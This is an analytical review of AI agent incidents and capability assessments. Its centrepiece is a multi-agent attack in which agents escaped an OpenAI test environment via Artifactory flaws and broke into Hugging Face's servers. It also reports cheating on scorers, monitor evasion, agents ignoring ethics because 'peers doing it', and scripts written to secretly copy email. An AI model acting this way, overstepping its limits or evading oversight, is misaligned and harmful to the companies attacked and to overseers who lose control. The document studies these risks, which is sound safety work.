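About ten hours after the board opened, another agent took over the founder's notes. It had the same task as the founder but a much larger budget. It assigned work to hundreds of other agents and issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

The agents also developed rules for working together. They named owners for shared files, placed holds on risky changes and set up personal mailboxes. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing messages cryptographically. The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody replied.

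The planning was impressive, but the attack didn't follow a master plan. The agent that assigned the most work had not made Hugging Face a priority. The search for credentials began when the founder asked the board whether anyone had any, and hundreds of agents changed course after another agent found a way to read Hugging Face's files. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the motive analysis joined partly because of an assignment or an agreed division of labour.

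Sustained execution was harder to do without. Agents began running commands at Hugging Face about 65 hours after the board opened, following many failed attempts. Agents also handed over their notes, which kept projects going after their own runs had ended. A group made up only of agents that lost track of their work after an hour would probably have stalled, though one such agent could have contributed a discovery.

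Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with much more time. They didn't test this, and they acknowledge that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. Activity fell sharply when the coordinators stopped on 12 July. The other agents may have depended on them, but many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, and the attack had produced nothing that helped with the scorer.

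### Breaking in

The agents needed technical skill to get out of OpenAI's test environment and then into Hugging Face. They got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, days after OpenAI blocked an earlier route.

Agents found the first Hugging Face credentials with little more than a search. OpenAI counts 14 of them, while Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked. Ordinary logins didn't give the agents access to the private data they wanted, and some tried asking for it. To get further, they had to find weaknesses in Hugging Face's own software. Once they could run commands on one machine, agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

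With less skill, they would probably have misused some exposed logins and stopped there. However, not every agent needed the skill to make each discovery. Suppose 500 agents each have an independent 1% chance of finding a way in. The chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%, and if it posts its method, the others can copy it. Communication therefore turned a rare success into an ability the whole group had. Testing agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate what they can do together.

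Access still mattered at every stage. The shared server gave the agents a place to write and a way out, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its public products. If it had tested each agent on an isolated machine, the agents could not have written to each other.

### One refusal

None of these abilities explains why the agents chose to attack. Many of them wrote that breaking into Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One concluded that the break-in was malicious and refused to take part. Another had a stolen key that would have let it delete Hugging Face's machines. It left them alone because of the ethical risk but kept exploring the company's systems. A third reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

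More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. These agents had already spent hours looking for ways to cheat, so this isn't a fair estimate of how often the models would agree to break into a company. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a person, and none that told one. The board may have made agents less likely to do so by giving them another authority to consult.

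### More than halfway to a takeover?

Cotra, one of the three investigators, considers the attack a huge step from the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, when a typical case was a single agent editing a test so that its code would pass. She wrote in a personal capacity that, compared with those cases, the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

She expects that within about six months leading agents will be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company, not that a takeover will happen by then. Such a group could recruit newer models and disable the systems meant to find it, while the company handed over more and more of its work. She is concerned that the agents' numbers, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness all increased together, and that another increase of this size might give agents a reason to try it.

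A competing interpretation is that the agents were only trying very hard to finish a task. OpenAI calls their actions a "byproduct" of attempts to solve the evaluations. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Much of the evidence fits this. When agents wrote about deception, they nearly always meant deceiving the automated scorer or an automated security check, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of hiding from people. But Fortune suggested, a month before the investigators published, that the models may not have considered it cheating. That hasn't held up, because the agents discussed at length the rule they were trying to get around.

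The task reading also doesn't easily explain why some agents risked their own tasks to help others. One agent agreed to end its run for an experiment when the board asked, even though it still had a very large budget. However, it had also decided that its own chances were close to zero. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, which may explain why the agents helped others. If so, they were pursuing something broader than the tasks OpenAI had set them.

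Both readings could be true. By Carlsmith's argument, an agent whose only goal is to pass a test can still end up controlling somebody's servers. The readings differ mainly on what comes next, and Cotra's "more than halfway" is a poor guide to that because nobody can measure the distance to a takeover, and the hardest steps may all be still to come. These agents never found a general way to fool even an automated scorer.

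A later event gives her concern some support, though. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left on OpenAI's package server, and used them to regain administrator control. The earlier agents may not have intended this, but the event shows that access can outlast the agents that first gained it.

### Do other incidents follow the same pattern?

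METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR collected them before the attack on Hugging Face, so they are a useful check on whether the attack's causes were typical. Each case is scored for *overreach* (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended limits) and *deception* (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both.

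The cases come from published reports, companies' private reports to METR, and METR's own tests. METR concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish them, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

The attack on Hugging Face fits this pattern, since it began with impossible tasks. The cryptocurrency and Medicare incidents, in which agents met obstacles on ordinary assignments, also fit it. Some of the runs behind the attack on myNetwork do too, since wrong instructions made the task look impossible.

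If difficulty triggers harmful actions, greater capability should have two opposite effects. A better agent gets stuck less often, but it has more forbidden options when it does. The first effect disappears for tasks that nobody can complete, and it shrinks if companies give better agents harder work.

The collection can't be used to rank capabilities, because METR scored what agents did and not which abilities they used. According to The Decoder, the recorded behaviours range from escaping a test environment to making up results. Escaping usually takes technical skill, whereas an agent can make up a result by writing a plausible paragraph. Fluency may therefore be enough for some of the deception in the collection, though it contributed little to the break-in at Hugging Face.

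An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November fits the pattern less well. The Hindustan Times reports that after an agent's context was reset, it wrote scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts and sent no email. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection, and doesn't mention a difficult task in its explanation.

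It is unclear how that training could have had this effect. The training may have shown the model many examples of such attacks, and the agent may have reproduced one after losing its earlier instructions. If so, writing the scripts required knowledge and some programming skill but no plan for reaching a goal. The incident would then be closer to a malfunction than to the attack on Hugging Face, although running the scripts might have done real harm.

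### Which incidents become public?

Public incidents are a biased sample. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents at least 80 times and had made only 27 of those cases public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). If the figures are right, about two thirds of the cases had not been made public. No court has yet tested these allegations.

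Publication can also come late. Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that two of the four incidents OpenAI disclosed in October were ones it rated "critical" but had not found or disclosed until months after they happened. Counts also depend heavily on how an incident is defined. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, recorded 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, according to the Hindustan Times, or roughly 340 in total, compared with 44 in METR's whole collection.

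The missing cases probably differ from the known ones. The agents that used Artifactory generated so much traffic that they crashed it. A single agent that did something forbidden and covered it up well would be much harder to find, so the record may make agents look less skilled at concealment than they are. Many of the best-known cases, including the misconfigured evaluations at Anthropic and Google, come from hacking tests, where technical skill will look important. A chatbot that misled thousands of users through a slant in its answers would probably not appear in the record.

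Even the detailed record of the Hugging Face attack has this problem. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board. Many of the tens of thousands of agents it launched never used the board, and the investigators didn't compare the two groups, so nobody can tell whether the agents that didn't use it were less capable, had easier tasks or never looked.

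## What do studies that measure several capabilities together find?

Researchers can avoid the bias in public incident records by giving several models the same tasks and counting every run. Huang and colleagues did so with 13 models and combined the results into a single risk score. METR assessed the most capable internal models at four AI companies. Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence in 19 earlier studies without running tests of their own.

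### One score from 29 tests

Huang and colleagues tested five Qwen models, five others with public weights, and three closed models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro). Their 29 tests cover 13 traits in three groups, which they call factors:

- *Misaligned motive* (*M*) covers curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy, which means seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety.
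- *Harm-enabling capability* (*C*) covers autonomy, hacking skill, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- *Monitoring evasion* (*E*) covers situational awareness, deception, persuasion, sabotage of monitoring, and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

Each trait has a score from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more risk. A factor's score is the average of its traits, and the overall score is the product of the factors:

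score = *M* × *C* × *E*

The models' overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. Huang and colleagues describe these scores as below a substantial level, but nobody knows what score would be dangerous. Each score is also the product of three fractions, which makes it look small. A model that scored 0.5 on every factor would get only 0.125.

Multiplying the three factors assumes that this kind of harm needs all of them. But each factor is itself an average, so a high score on one trait can make up for a low score on another. In an invented example, one model scores 0.7 for hazardous knowledge and 0.2 for both autonomy and hacking, while another scores 0.3 for knowledge and 0.4 for the other two. Both get a capability score of 0.37, although the second model scores twice as high on autonomy and hacking, which an agent needs to break into a computer.

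A high score on one factor can also hide a low score on another. Qwen3-14B, the smallest model, was much worse than the others at autonomous work and hacking, but its overall score was comparable to that of MiniMax-M2.5, which has about 16 times as many parameters.

### Does the score predict harm?

Huang and colleagues compared the scores with the models' behaviour in 400 simulated cases (20 variants of each of 20 scenarios). In each case, the agent had tools, an ordinary task such as summarising documents or analysing server logs, and an opportunity to do something harmful. Some scenarios included other agents that it could compete or conspire with. An agent failed a case if it took the harmful action and a monitor running on GPT-4.1 didn't detect it.

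Models with higher scores failed more often. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But the sample had only 13 models, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.54 to 0.95 by the usual approximation. That interval also assumes the models are independent, even though five of them belong to the Qwen family.

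The correlation fell to 0.57 when Huang and colleagues compared individual scenarios as well as models. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight line accounts for about 71% of the variation in the model averages but only 32% for individual scenarios. The score is therefore much more useful for identifying risky models than for predicting which situations will lead a particular model to cause harm.

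The 0.84 is partly a result of the study's design. Huang and colleagues built every scenario from one motive, one capability and one form of evasion, all taken from the 13 traits that make up the score. The simulations could not include harm with any other cause, so they can't show whether the list of traits is complete. The definition of failure also guarantees that evasion matters. The PocketOS agent destroyed a live database without hiding anything, but a simulated agent that did the same in view of the monitor would not have failed the case.

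Even with this overlap, models' answers on the motive tests could easily have been unrelated to what they did in the simulations. The ten tests used short questions and gave the model no tools, while the simulations required it to act over many steps.

### Which abilities differ between models?

Hazardous knowledge scores varied little between models, from 0.58 to 0.74. Hazardous knowledge is one of three traits in the capability average, so it can change that average by no more than about 0.05 between models. Autonomy and hacking skill varied much more. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because these two traits depend on long-term planning, adapting to a changing environment and carrying out many steps reliably.

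The difference between hazardous knowledge and competence is clearest in Qwen3-14B, which had roughly as much of this knowledge as the larger models but lacked the competence to work autonomously or exploit software. Some harms may still require the knowledge, but testing for it would be a poor way to tell these models apart.

Overall capability didn't determine the ranking either. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed fewer of the simulated cases. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the two models' different scores for monitoring evasion.

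The models were good at recognising monitoring, with an average situational awareness score of 0.71. They acted on that awareness much less, averaging 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had strong situational awareness but was far less willing than Gemini 3 Pro to take concrete action against monitoring.

These averages are on different scales, however. The situational awareness score is the share of correct answers, and in one of its two tests the model chose among four stages of development, so guessing would score 0.25. The sandbagging score is how far the model's accuracy drops when it has a reason to do badly. A low sabotage score could mean that the model refused or that it tried and failed. The gap between recognising and acting is probably real, but these averages are a poor measure of its size.

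Switching on written reasoning made three Qwen models more capable, especially at autonomous work, and raised their motive scores by 18% to 33%. Qwen3.5-122B's motive score, for example, rose from 0.29 to 0.39.

It is less clear that these models became more inclined to cause harm. The largest change was in how much they favoured AI over people. Huang and colleagues measured this by having models choose between equally competent people and AI systems, and between unlabelled texts by human and AI authors. A model could favour AI-written prose without being inclined to break any rule. One of the curiosity tests raises a model's risk score when the model asks the user to clarify an ambiguous request, which is often the safest response.

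### Harm or obedience?

A more serious problem with the simulations is that some prompts included instructions to do the harmful thing. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to analyse a malware sample and then delete it. The system prompt, which contains an agent's standing instructions, included an instruction under the heading "Unauthorized Exploit Hoarding" to keep a hidden copy of the dangerous part before deleting the sample. In its written reasoning, the agent listed making the copy among the things it needed to do.

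That agent followed one instruction and violated another. If a company had written the system prompt, most people would blame the company, and the case would be closer to misuse than to autonomous harmful action. Other prompts were less explicit. When an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro ran short of memory, it shut down other programs. Its prompt had suggested this without ordering it, by describing direct shutdowns as one of the usual ways to compete for limited resources.

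A model's failure rate therefore combines its willingness to obey harmful instructions with its tendency to choose harm on its own. An obedient model might fail many of these cases and still behave well when nobody suggests harm. To separate the two, researchers could run the same scenarios without the parts of the prompts that suggest harm and see how much of the failure rate remains.

Huang and colleagues changed one factor directly by training Qwen3.5-27B on examples that addressed its three worst motive traits (self-preservation, favouring AI and sycophancy). Its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, while its average on five general tests hardly changed (86.2 to 85.7). Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect from this model reduced the failure rate further, to 22%.

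The model became safer after the training while staying about as capable, so some of the simulated harm depended on its inclinations. The training may simply have taught it to refuse more of the harmful instructions. Huang and colleagues did not try weakening the model's dangerous abilities, because they thought this would also make it less useful. Their evidence about capabilities therefore comes from comparing models that also differ in many other ways.

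### What METR found inside four companies

METR's assessment covers stronger models in more realistic conditions. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored agents.

METR assessed whether these agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

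The agents were strongest where they could easily check their progress, such as in finding software flaws or making programs run faster. In a test called MirrorCode, agents had to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code, and they completed tasks that would take a person weeks. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries.

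The difference probably comes from feedback. An agent recreating a program can run its version, compare the output with the original and try again hundreds of times. But an agent that has secretly gained access to a server and must decide whether to expand to another one tonight can't try both options. The right choice depends on what the security team already suspects, and the agent may learn that it chose badly only when somebody shuts it down. Developers would also find this kind of judgment harder to train, because no simple program can score it.

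This would explain why METR thought agents could start a rogue deployment but not defend one. Starting one is mostly technical work with quick feedback. Keeping it running while people are looking for it requires predicting what they will do and making choices the agent can't safely test.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that models' need to reason in writing is another obstacle. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled its monitoring systems with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Because the most advanced models still had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, METR thought they would find it very hard to defeat the monitors.

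The attack on Hugging Face, about four months later, partly fits METR's conclusions. The agents made rapid technical progress but badly misjudged how their test was scored, which they had no way to check. But they made little effort to hide from people, so the attack doesn't show how long a rogue deployment could survive if it tried to stay hidden.

Companies that gave METR access could leave the project without any public notice until they approved the release of their private information, and they could redact that information. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report is therefore good evidence about what leading agents could do as a group, but it doesn't show which abilities made one company's agents more dangerous than another's.

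The exercise is also getting old. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but it doesn't seem to have published a second edition. Its later reviews are narrower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on Anthropic's account. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on much more private data but covers only the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

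The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the same investigation found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If the estimate is right, an assessment from March could have gone out of date quickly. Strategic judgment was already lagging behind, so it may not have improved as fast as the rest.

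### How strong is the evidence?

Uuk and colleagues examined how trustworthy studies of this kind are. They chose eight properties that could contribute to loss of control and found 19 studies that tested at least one of them. Some studies tested several properties, so there were 25 combinations of study and property to grade.

Three of the researchers graded each combination on whether the study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all the important parts of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. The possible grades were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient".

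A single "insufficient" grade made the evidence speculative. Otherwise, depending on the result, the property was weakly plausible or weakly implausible if most grades were "cautious", and highly plausible or highly implausible if most were "reasonable". These labels describe the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. The table shows the overall verdicts and how they would change if the graders were stricter or more generous.

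| Property | Results for | Results against | Verdict | Strict grading | Generous grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
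| Reward hacking | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

(Goal misgeneralisation means that a model learns a goal that gives good results in training but leads it astray elsewhere.)

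None of the eight properties is well established. Strategic deception has the broadest evidence, but most of it comes from experiments that prompted or strongly guided the model. The evidence for agency comes mainly from programming and other technical tasks, and Uuk and colleagues found no test of whether those skills carry over to more dangerous work. No study received a "reasonable" grade for how well its results would hold outside the experiment.

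The verdicts can't be used to rank the properties. Six of the eight have the same label, and 79% of the individual grades were "proceed with caution". All the graders agreed on only 60% of the 75 final grades, although complete disagreement was rare. Persuasion and agency also got the same verdict even though the persuasion studies used controlled experiments with people and the agency studies mostly measured work on computers.

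Uuk and colleagues searched for studies only until August 2025, so their review includes neither the large persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues nor any of the incidents of 2026. The incidents are better evidence than the graded studies in one respect, because they happened on real systems. The rating "weakly plausible" does not mean that an agent's ability to break into a company is still in doubt. Uuk and colleagues say that weak evidence is a reason to gather more evidence rather than dismiss the risk.

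### Are models aware of their situation?

Huang and colleagues gave their 13 models an average score of 0.71 for situational awareness, while Uuk and colleagues found the same property weakly implausible. Both findings can be right because the studies used different definitions, models and standards of proof.

Uuk and colleagues' definition includes acting on what the model knows about its situation, but Huang and colleagues' score covers only recognition. They asked models which stage of development they were in and whether any nearby files belonged to a monitoring system. They measured what models do about monitoring in separate categories, sandbagging and sabotage, where the average scores were about 0.2. Including action in the recognition score would have made it much lower.

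The models also differed in age. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies, which covered systems released up to mid-2025. The most influential, by Phuong and colleagues (2025), was the only one to get mostly reasonable grades, and the models in that study failed its situational awareness tasks. Huang and colleagues tested several newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The hardest disagreement to resolve is about what a correct answer proves, since the model may only have memorised it. Uuk and colleagues graded a set of questions by Laine and colleagues (2024) as evidence against situational awareness, partly because models that scored higher on it also scored higher on a general knowledge test. Huang and colleagues adapted one of their two tests from that set, so part of the 0.71 comes from a method that Uuk and colleagues consider hard to interpret.

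The verdict on Uuk and colleagues' study is also fragile, because it is the only one of the eight that changes direction under more generous grading. Two of the three graders rated Phuong and colleagues' study reasonable on what it measured, and two rated it reasonable on how much it covered. If one of the two had been more cautious on either question, the study would have dropped to weakly implausible.

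Later evidence suggests that newer models often recognise their circumstances, but not reliably. In Anthropic's misconfigured hacking tests, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real, but Mythos 5 did not. A single score can't describe this ability well, because a model may be good at spotting a familiar kind of test but bad at noticing that a supposed test is real.

### Where the three assessments agree

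Huang and colleagues found that carrying out long technical work is now a major strength of leading models and accounts for much of the difference between strong and weak ones. METR also found it to be a major strength. Uuk and colleagues are more cautious, but the evidence they accept for agency comes from the same kind of work.

All three also found less evidence of success against an active opponent. METR found that agents were weak at stealth, and in the study by Phuong and colleagues, models mostly failed to deceive consistently without being detected. Huang and colleagues' low sabotage scores are consistent with this, though they may reflect unwillingness rather than a lack of skill. A lack of skill could disappear as models improve, while unwillingness depends on how developers train them.

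This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because two of the three agency studies that Uuk and colleagues graded were METR's own, and Huang and colleagues chose factors similar to METR's means, motive and opportunity. Huang and colleagues rely entirely on artificial tests, while METR gave little weight to propensity tests and staged demonstrations of misalignment, and relied more on how agents had behaved in real work.

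Newer tests support the finding that the most capable models aren't necessarily the worst behaved. The safety company Gray Swan measured how often agents exploited loopholes in 25 scenarios, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, although it had completed AISI's hardest hacking simulation in every run. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate was 62.8%. These tests are also artificial, and a model that is better at recognising them could get a low rate without being safer in real use.
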